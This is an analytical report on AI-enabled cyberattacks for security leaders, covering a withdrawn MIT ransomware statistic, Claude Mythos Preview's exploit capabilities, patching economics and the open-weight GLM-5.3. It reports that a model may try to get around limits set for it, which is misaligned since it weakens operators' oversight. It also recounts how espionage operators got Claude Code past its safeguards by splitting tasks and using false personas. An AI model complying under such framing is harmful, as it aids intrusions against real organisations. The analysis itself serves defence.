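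MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that a note in its place said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Michael Siegel, the lead author, said its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now. Those points are defensible, but they don't establish the figure in the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". MIT Sloan also removed the references to the paper from its own article on the research, by Church, and retitled it *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. No revised version of the paper seems to have appeared.

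By then the figure had been circulating for weeks. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security trade site, that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar had also repeated it, in *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a technology vendor's marketing post dated a week after the withdrawal, attributed the figure to MIT Sloan and applied it to "current ransomware attacks". The wording got stronger at each step. The body of the paper linked attacks to gangs that used AI, its summary described AI as driving the attacks, and the vendor's post described AI as automating, personalising and amplifying them.

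MIT's name helped spread the 80% figure. Gooding explains that the MIT programme that published the paper is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on research. The authors' recommendations included AI-driven risk quantification, and they cited a Safe Security page in support. Gooding writes for Socket, which also sells security software, but anyone can check her main points against the paper.

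A CISO who had looked at how ransomware gangs get in would have bought different defences. Gooding cites Verizon's 2025 breach report, in which stolen credentials and software vulnerabilities remained the main entry points. Beaumont pointed to infostealers (malware that collects saved passwords) and a lack of multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication works against a stolen password whether or not attackers used AI to steal it.

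### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The 80% estimate is worthless, but that is not evidence that the true figure is near zero. Some critics came close to that conclusion. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and an incident-response manager replied that he hadn't either. These first-hand accounts are useful evidence about ransomware up to 2025, but a CISO could easily have taken them as a reason to ignore attackers' use of AI altogether.

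Two weeks after MIT withdrew the paper, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes an operation detected in mid-September to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, against about 30 organisations. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), these included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts.

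The operators split each attack into small tasks and gave the model false personas, which got them past its safeguards. According to MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, Claude then searched for vulnerabilities, exploited them, harvested credentials, moved through networks and extracted data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure needs the same care as the ransomware one, because it depends on how tasks are counted, such as whether a thousand automated scans count as one task or a thousand.

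Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses or file fingerprints that the attackers used. Defenders normally share these so that others can search their logs. Without them, a company could not check whether it had been a target, and outside investigators could not test Anthropic's account.

The complaint is fair, but it applies to some parts of the account more than others. Anthropic could read the prompts and the model's replies, so it was best placed to know that the group had used Claude and for what. It was less well placed to know who the operators worked for or what the victims lost. It also had mixed interests, because in publishing the report it advertised a capable model but admitted that spies had got that model to break into companies.

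Repetition made the account look better supported than it was. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents. Its entry *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) refers to "confirmed breaches", but the press coverage behind it was based on Anthropic's report. MITRE's later entry is more cautious about attribution, calling the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

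Evidence from 2026 makes this type of attack more plausible but does not confirm the details of this one. The AI Incident Database's page *AI agent system developers* lists a case in which suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems and steal personnel records. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation run by an AI agent. Sysdig's evidence differs in kind from Anthropic's because Sysdig investigated the intrusion itself and did not build the model. A CISO who dismissed AI ransomware as a vendor's invention in October 2025 would have been wrong within a year.

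### Grading the evidence

In November 2026, the security writer Daniel Miessler published *AI Hacking Incidents*, a dataset of 289 reports of attacks since 2023 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Each report has one of three grades for the quality of its evidence.

| Grade | Evidence required | Reports | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as prompts or a recording | 146 | Five state-linked groups' use of ChatGPT, February 2024 |
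| Strong | A credible firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as comments in the code | 110 | FunkSec's ransomware, December 2024 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 | A cloned voice of Ferrari's chief executive, July 2024 |

A report counts as "confirmed" here if somebody with a good view of the attack vouches for the use of AI, even if nobody else has checked. Only 57 of the 289 reports have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed reports lack a second one. A team can separately record how directly the publisher observed the AI and how many publishers had evidence of their own. Anthropic's account would score high on the first and low on the second.

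The grades also don't measure how much AI mattered. In 197 of the reports, including the one on the Arup fraud, AI only assisted a human. AI ran the attack semi-autonomously in 67 and on its own in 25.

The dataset offers a rough check on the MIT paper. Of its 27 reports for 2024, only two name a gang from the paper's count, Black Basta and FunkSec, and both reports are graded strong. Counting every attack by these two gangs, as the paper does, gives 263 of 2,811 attacks, or 9%. The true share could be higher, because gangs can use AI without anyone noticing. But the published evidence supports at most about 9%, and even that figure treats all of a gang's attacks as AI attacks based on one report.

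### Why the count more than doubled

*AI Hacking Incidents* has 80 reports for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200. The number of reports depends on both how many attacks happen and what share of them somebody notices and publishes, so a steep rise in reports need not mean an equally steep rise in attacks. If attacks and the published share had each grown by 50%, reports would have more than doubled.

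The published share has very probably grown. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and security reports, lists one attacker label for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for its September 2026 misuse report. If each of those 37 became an entry in the dataset, they would account for more than a third of the increase. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, says he built the site over the preceding few weeks, and reports from 2023 or 2024 may have been harder to find by then. However, victims and investigators had not yet written up many of the October and November attacks, which biases the data in the opposite direction.

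The mix of attacks is more informative than the total. AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 reports for 2025 and in 79 of the 177 for 2026, a rise from 16% to 45%. Reports in which it only assisted a human rose from 67 to 98. If the increase came only from more publishing, both kinds should have grown at about the same rate. Publishers may prefer dramatic cases, which could explain some of the shift, but it is hard to explain a sixfold rise in one kind and a rise of less than 50% in the other that way. Official warnings in autumn 2026 also point to a real increase.

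None of this gives a growth rate that a CISO could use in an expected-loss calculation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, from a separate MIT project, warns that voluntary reporting biases its collection and that readers should treat trends as indicative. An insurer could produce a better measure by taking 500 ransomware claims each year, having investigators check each one for AI use by the same definition, and publishing the share that involved it. This would also supply the denominator that the MIT paper lacked.

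### What one clue is worth

Investigators often have to infer AI use from traces. The OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) describes an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability. Google's analysts attributed the exploit to AI partly because its code contained tutorial-style comments. The OECD entry treats these signs as confirmation. Bayes' rule can be used to check how much such a clue should change the probability that AI was used.

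Suppose a security team thinks, before looking at any evidence, that there is a 5% chance that AI ran a particular attack. The team then finds a clue that is three times as likely to appear if AI ran the attack as if a human did. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 3 = 0.158

probability = 0.158 / (1 + 0.158) ≈ 14%.

Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such attacks, AI ran 50 and humans ran 950. If the clue appears in 60% of the AI-run attacks and 20% of the human-run ones, it appears in 30 AI-run attacks and 190 human-run ones. The team is looking at one of those 220 attacks, and AI ran 30 of them, or about 14%.

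The tidy comments nearly tripled the probability that AI ran the attack, but a human still probably ran it. To reach 50% from this prior, the team would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if AI ran the attack as if a human did. A provider's logs of the prompts could be that strong. The comments are weaker evidence. They may be a good sign that AI wrote the exploit, but human criminals also use AI to write code that they then run themselves.

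A second, independent clue with the same ratio would raise the probability to 32%. Tidy comments and tidy variable names are not independent, since a model that writes one usually writes the other. Similarly, a tenth newspaper article based on Anthropic's report should barely change anyone's estimate, because the newspaper would have run it whether or not the report was accurate.

The 5% prior is invented, and the result depends on it. With a prior of 20%, the same clue leads to 43%. The incident dataset cannot supply the prior because it leaves out attacks in which nobody suspected AI.

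### Questions to ask before a statistic moves money

A CISO can test most AI statistics in a few minutes by asking who did the counting, out of how many, by what definition, and who sells the remedy. Gooding describes a 2025 survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security vendor CrowdStrike, in which 38% of CISOs named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. This figure has a clear denominator, but it measures concern about attacks rather than the number of attacks, and CrowdStrike sells protection against them. If some of those CISOs had read the 80% figure that autumn, their answers may partly reflect the influence of the MIT paper.

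The remaining question is whether AI has changed the losses from ransomware or only the attackers' methods. A company with a 2% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost $3 million has an expected annual loss of $60,000. If 80% of gangs start writing their emails with AI, but attacks succeed as often and cost as much as before, the expected loss is still $60,000 and the budget needn't change. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI is not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime, and that criminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income rather than when a new technology arrives.

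AI also appears to have begun affecting the size of the loss. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, reports that some extortion groups, including FulcrumSec, use AI to gain leverage and extract larger payments. If $1 million of the company's $3 million loss were ransom, and AI raised the ransom by half, the expected annual loss would rise from $60,000 to $70,000. That would justify spending at most another $10,000 a year on protection, and only if the protection removed the whole increase. Backups do little against a gang that threatens to publish stolen data, so the company may do better to pay staff to delete records it no longer needs.

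A victim who paid JADEPUFFER's ransom would almost certainly have got nothing back, possibly because of incompetence. ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, notes that the program generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never stored it anywhere the attackers could recover it. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, and Sysdig thought the model might have reproduced it from its training data. A company that had planned to pay such attackers as a last resort would need offline backups that it has practised restoring.

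## Choosing what to buy after Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model with unusual hacking ability, and said it would not release the model to the public. CISOs had to decide whether to buy tools that find software flaws, pay people to fix flaws faster, or keep their existing plans. This dispute was about what a model could do in tests, before criminals were likely to have anything like it, whereas the ransomware dispute was about what attackers had already done.

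### The restricted release and the reactions

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that replaced a normal release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Among them was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other AI developers to reach the same ability before long, and warned that the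 fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

The developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) the same day. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". According to telecomlive, a telecoms news site, he was replying to AISLE, a security company that said smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis.

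Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, is often grouped with LeCun, but he agreed only partly with LeCun's dismissal. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" but thought it might still wreak havoc. He gave Anthropic credit for holding it back and called for governments to oversee such releases. He also passed on a friend's complaint that outsiders could not tell justified panic from advertising. The complaint was fair in April, when almost nobody outside the programme could test the model, but outside testers have since supplied much of the missing evidence.

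### Writing exploits

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills. Someone who reads a mail server's code may notice that it copies incoming messages into a space too small for them. That flaw may only crash the server. To exploit it, an attacker has to choose the bytes of a message so precisely that the server runs the attacker's commands, and usually has to get past several layers of protection. An attacker needs both skills, whereas a defender can fix a flaw without writing an exploit.

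The evidence for a leap in capability is strongest for exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in turning flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws and succeeded in exploiting them twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The target was a test program without the browser's sandbox (the layer that confines a hijacked web page), and Mozilla had already patched the flaws, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over an up-to-date browser. The comparison still holds because both models faced the same easy target. In a separate case, Mythos Preview chained four flaws and also escaped a browser's sandbox.

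All of those researchers work for Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports results on two newer tests led by academics. ExploitBench has 41 old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the engine's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run its own code, and no other model did this for any of them with the same setup. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each, with the protections off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but the ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts.

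Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch found some basis for the claim that the two models were equal, because a few early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5.

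On the old trend, a model as good at writing exploits as Claude Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026, seven months later than its actual arrival in April. That gap matters less for budgeting than for news coverage, because a CISO who plans a year ahead should have been preparing for such a model in either case. At the top of the interval, the gap would be 13 months, which is longer than one annual budget cycle.

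### Finding flaws

The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. The most striking evidence against them is Epoch AI's count of the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 large software organisations published. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In a later update, Epoch AI put June's count at more than 3.5 times that of the highest month before the announcement.

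But Anthropic had just given these companies and others up to $100 million of free searching, and OpenAI had started a similar effort. A company that searches ten times as hard will find more flaws even with an old model. A fair test would give both models the same code and budget. Mozilla's experience comes fairly close. Its engineers fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as they found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though a larger search could explain part of the difference.

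The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had the opposite experience. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and several AI tools had already scanned it. The result shows how little remains to be found after that much scrutiny, which hardly any company has given its own code. For most CISOs, this is a reason to run the older, cheaper tools first.

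AISLE's claim supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than LeCun's reply suggested. AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than searching a whole operating system for it, and AISLE sells its own AI security products. Its record of finding flaws is stronger evidence. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, checked the flaws Anthropic had listed publicly and found several that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. In the encryption library OpenSSL, AISLE had found a flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

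Anthropic's own totals also need to be adjusted downward. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed 91% of them as real flaws but only 62% as high or critical. At that rate, only about 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical would deserve that rating, as Anthropic acknowledged. That is still a large number, and a false-alarm rate of 9% is low enough to save reviewers a lot of time.

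The searches were also cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 and found several dozen problems besides the 27-year-old one.

### A network with nobody watching

An exploit gets an intruder into one machine, but doing serious damage usually requires many more steps to move through the network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models could take over a simulated company network. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview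 succeeded 73% of the time.

The model at first failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. Epoch AI notes that the institute later saw the version released to partners complete it in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts at each simulation, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

These networks had no security staff and little intrusion-detection software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, a long attack is more likely to fail because each step that sets off an alarm gives somebody a chance to notice and disconnect a machine. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that defenders would spot the intruder and end the attack, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.95³², or about 19%, and a success rate of 30% would drop to about 6%.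 The 5% is an invented figure, and a careful attacker would set off fewer alarms than a model that is not penalised for them.

The institute therefore limited its claim to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered. Plenty of companies run networks like that.

### What security leaders heard

In the weeks after the announcement, several groups advised CISOs on how to respond. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the SANS Institute, which sells security training, published *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, a briefing on how to build a "Mythos-ready" security programme. Koetzle's *From the RSAC Global CISO Community* collected advice from security leaders in groups run by RSAC, which organises a large security conference. Some of these leaders had used Mythos Preview.

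The briefing and RSAC's members both advise security teams to start by using AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in their own code and in the systems that build and release it. RSAC's members add that nobody needs Mythos Preview for this, because most companies have not yet done it with the models they can already buy. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since some of the RSAC contributors had also reviewed the briefing.

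Some of RSAC's members had already given themselves 24 hours to fix flaws in internet-facing systems, where 30 days was conventional and 15 was common for more critical systems. The members want companies to rank flaws by whether an attacker can reach and exploit them, plan a "surge mode" for weeks when too many critical alerts arrive at once, and get executives' permission in advance to shut down systems that cannot be fixed in time. They also suggest sorting suppliers into those a company can replace and those it has to help. They warn that faster patching will cause more outages and say boards should be told this before the first outage happens.

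A third position is that the fundamentals suffice: install updates, require a second login step, limit what each account can reach and keep good logs. Chatham House had argued for wider adoption of such basics well before Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute recommends nearly the same list in response to its own tests, and Anthropic told network defenders in May to "get the basics right". The remaining dispute is about speed. Most auditors have counted patching within 30 days as following the fundamentals. Carlini and colleagues describe exploits that the model built using only a published flaw's identifier and the code change that fixed it. One took under a day and cost less than $2,000. If attackers can do the same, a company that takes 30 days to install a patch gives them about 29 days to use the exploit.

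### No-regret measures and bets on the forecast

Much of this advice rests on the forecast that attackers will soon have similar capabilities, which RSAC's members tell CISOs to assume. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June when about 150 more organisations joined, predicted that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Access controls would not keep attackers from using an open-weight model with the same ability, because anyone could download and run it.

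A CISO can avoid judging the forecast for some purchases. A no-regret measure is a control worth its cost in every scenario under consideration. Suppose a company considers two scenarios for the coming year, one in which criminals get models like Mythos Preview and one in which they do not. These costs and savings are invented:

| Measure | Annual cost | Loss avoided if criminals do not get such models | Loss avoided if they do |
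| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours | $150,000 | $180,000 | $600,000 |
| Patch every system within 24 hours | $1.2 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |

Fast patching of the exposed systems pays in both scenarios, so the company can buy it without settling the argument between LeCun and Anthropic. Extending the rule to every system doesn't pay in either. It costs $1.2 million and replaces the smaller programme, so the company would spend an extra $1.05 million to avoid an extra $120,000 in losses if criminals don't get such models, or $900,000 if they do. Comparing the larger programme with doing nothing, instead of with the next cheaper option, would hide this. With probability p that criminals get such models, the larger programme avoids $300,000 + p × $1.2 million in losses, so it would appear to pay whenever p is above 0.75.

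The main recommendations can be sorted in the same way, though the answer differs from company to company.

| Recommendation | No-regret measure? |
| --- | --- |
| Second login step, separated networks, good logs | Yes. They work against ordinary criminals and do not depend on any single patch. |
| Rank flaws by whether attackers can reach them | Yes. It saves work even when few flaws arrive. |
| Agree in advance when to shut systems down | Yes. The cost is a few meetings. |
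| Scan the company's own code with available AI models | Yes, if the company writes software and has engineers free to fix what the scan finds. |
| Surge mode | The written plan is. Permanent extra staff are a bet on the forecast. |
| Replace weak suppliers | Only where the supplier was already a problem. |
| Apply for access to a Mythos-class model | No. It pays only after cheaper models stop finding much. |

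The briefing's first instruction is on the safer side of this table because it would be sound even if Mythos Preview were not a major advance. Opus 4.6 had already found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic's researchers looked. Security teams can also apply for access to the stronger models, and Anthropic has offered three levels of access since October. But RSAC's members found that Mythos Preview may try to get around the limits set for it, so buyers have to pay for a secure place to run it and people to check its output, as well as the licence.

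### Found faster than fixed

Project Glasswing has produced unusually good data on the difference between finding flaws and fixing them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, recorded what the dashboard showed in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
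| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number waiting tripled because more than six new reports arrived for every new patch. The true backlog may be smaller, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so they may include false alarms, and it can miss patches that maintainers release quietly. But the models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A released patch also protects nobody until users install it, which the European survey found can take months.

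Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and paid teams can move faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning product, companies used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. They had the authority and staff to change the code.

The easiest useful test for a company is to check its own backlog of unfixed flaws. If a team finds 20 serious flaws a month and fixes 15, a tool that doubles the findings to 40 will not increase the number of fixes, although it will let the team choose the worst 15 out of 40. Another engineer who can fix five more a month would let the team fix all 20. The extra findings can also be a liability. Some RSAC members with access to Mythos Preview were holding on to flaws they had found in open-source projects, because it was unclear who would fix them and attackers could use them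 if they leaked.

### How much to spend on each

A CISO can compare the two queues to see which one to shorten, but the comparison doesn't show how much to spend and leaves out the attacker's response. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) includes both. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice. Here the defender buys protection, and the attacker then decides whether to look for a way in and how hard. The paper is about AI systems, but the economic part of its model would apply to any software.

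The game concerns a single vulnerability. The defender finds and neutralises it at a rate m, while the attacker's search rate depends on how much effort it pays for in advance. A break-in happens only if the attacker finds the vulnerability before the defender neutralises it, and lasts until the defender ends it, which happens at a rate μ. Each month of access earns the attacker money and costs the defender money. The defender can pay to raise m, μ or both.

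The paper calls the second capability "repair", which can mislead. It means ending a break-in that has already happened, so the relevant spending is on detection and incident response. Finding a flaw and patching it before anyone exploits it both count under m.

The attacker gives up once

m × μ ≥ vr/c,

where v is what a month of access is worth to the attacker, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds the flaw, and c is what that unit costs. In words, the defender has to be fast enough at the two jobs taken together, and the standard rises when attacking gets more lucrative or cheaper. Because the rates multiply, being twice as fast at ending break-ins deters an attacker as much as being twice as fast at finding flaws. An attacker who expects to lose access within days has less reason to spend weeks searching.

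Deterring every attack is not always worth the money. If both kinds of protection cost more than the losses they prevent, the defender should buy nothing extra. If either is cheap enough, the defender should buy just enough to make the attacker give up. At prices in between, the defender should buy some protection and accept that some attacks will succeed.

One of the paper's examples, with dollars and months added as units, shows the middle case. The defender initially finds the flaw at a rate of once a month and ends break-ins at the same rate. A month of access costs the defender $800,000 and earns the attacker $400,000. The attacker can buy enough effort to find the flaw once a month for $100,000, and does best by buying exactly that much, so both sides find the flaw at the same rate. Raising m by one a month costs the defender $150,000, and raising μ by one costs $200,000. The table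 gives the best amount to spend under each plan, rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Extra spending on | Amount | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Spending plus loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | 50% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Finding only | $117,000 | 33% | $267,000 | $383,000 |
| Response only | $130,000 | 36% | $174,000 | $303,000 |
| Both | $140,000 | 33% | $163,000 | $303,000 |
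| Deterring every attack | $343,000 | 0% | $0 | $343,000 |

Buying both finding and response is best, but it beats response alone by only a few hundred dollars, and $127,000 of the $140,000 goes to response. Spending on finding alone makes a break-in just as unlikely as the mixed plan does, but each break-in still lasts a month on average, compared with about 18 days under the mixed plan.

The model also gives a rough idea of how AI changes the best plan. If AI halved the attacker's costs and changed nothing else, the best plan in this example would put all the extra money into response. If it instead made finding cheaper for the defender, full deterrence would become the best plan once the price of raising m fell from $150,000 to $100,000. That threshold is proportional to the attacker's costs, so if AI halved the price of searching for both sides, the defender's price would fall to $75,000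 but the threshold would fall to $50,000, and full deterrence still wouldn't be worth buying. Project Glasswing can be read as an attempt to cut the price for defenders first.

Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative, so the $127,000 is not suitable for a budget. Real attackers can't see how fast a company responds, and many try thousands of companies at once instead of studying one. A more serious problem for this decision is the model's assumption that a defender who finds a flaw has also fixed it. The Glasswing dashboard shows how wrong that assumption can be. If the company in the example fixed only half of its extra findings before an attacker arrived, the effective price of raising m would double to $300,000, and the company should not pay to find more flaws until it had improved its ability to fix them.

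A company that mostly runs other people's software has little code of its own to scan, so it should put new money into patching internet-facing systems quickly and into detecting and stopping break-ins. A company that writes its own software could begin with a $20,000 scan using a publicly available model, provided it first sets aside engineers' time to deal with the results. If the team resolves the serious findings within a month, it can take on a second, deeper scan. If half of them are still open, the next $20,000 should pay for engineers' time to fix them.

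## Testing the forecast of disaster from the open-weight model GLM-5.3

Some of the security purchases proposed after Claude Mythos Preview made sense only if criminals soon got a comparable model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that comes close to Mythos Preview in some tests. Z.ai can't screen requests or close accounts when people run the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own machines. After the release, CISOs knew that criminals could get such a model and could start checking what happened as a result.

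### The forecasts of April 2026

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes some of the warnings that followed the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread and that the fallout could be severe. On 9 April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model would give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's developers) and that "it would be chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

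Anthropic said only that the consequences could be severe, so a year without severe harm would not refute its forecast. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were more definite about the harm, but they were describing attackers who had Mythos Preview when hardly anyone had patched the flaws it could find. None of the quoted passages gives a date, a probability or a measure of harm.

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast that attackers would probably exploit more known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months, which would raise the risk of large-scale disruption and data breaches. This forecast is more modest and easier to check.

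### How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and gave selected security partners access first. It released the weights around the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai came close to having one in under three.

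Z.ai's own tests support both an alarming and a reassuring reading. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of the 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. On ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, released only two months before GLM-5.3. Z.ai achieved the improvement over GLM-5.2 by training the same model further on a wider range of tasks.

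Models are improving so fast that reassuring test results can quickly go out of date. In July the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model. It did not manage to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20. NIST, the American standards institute, gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32%, and GLM-5.3 beat that score within weeks.

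Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in late September. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Chance could easily explain a gap that small. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. The interval would be wider if many attempts targeted the same flaws.

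Anthropic has a commercial interest in the debate over open models, because it sells access to closed ones. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution about open models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, who wants more American ones. But Anthropic gains little commercially from announcing that a free download nearly matches a model it had restricted. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who ran the comparison, also report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. That matters less than it would for a closed model, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to drop its safeguards.

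The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of test results and found a longer lag. The difference matters for the forecast because CAISI's lag, counted back from August, reaches April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while the lag based on Epoch's index reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

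Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured the lag in July, using GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated 32-step network attack. AISI warned that these results could not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had just made.

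GLM-5.3 still seems to be weak at long attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multistage attack scenarios. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

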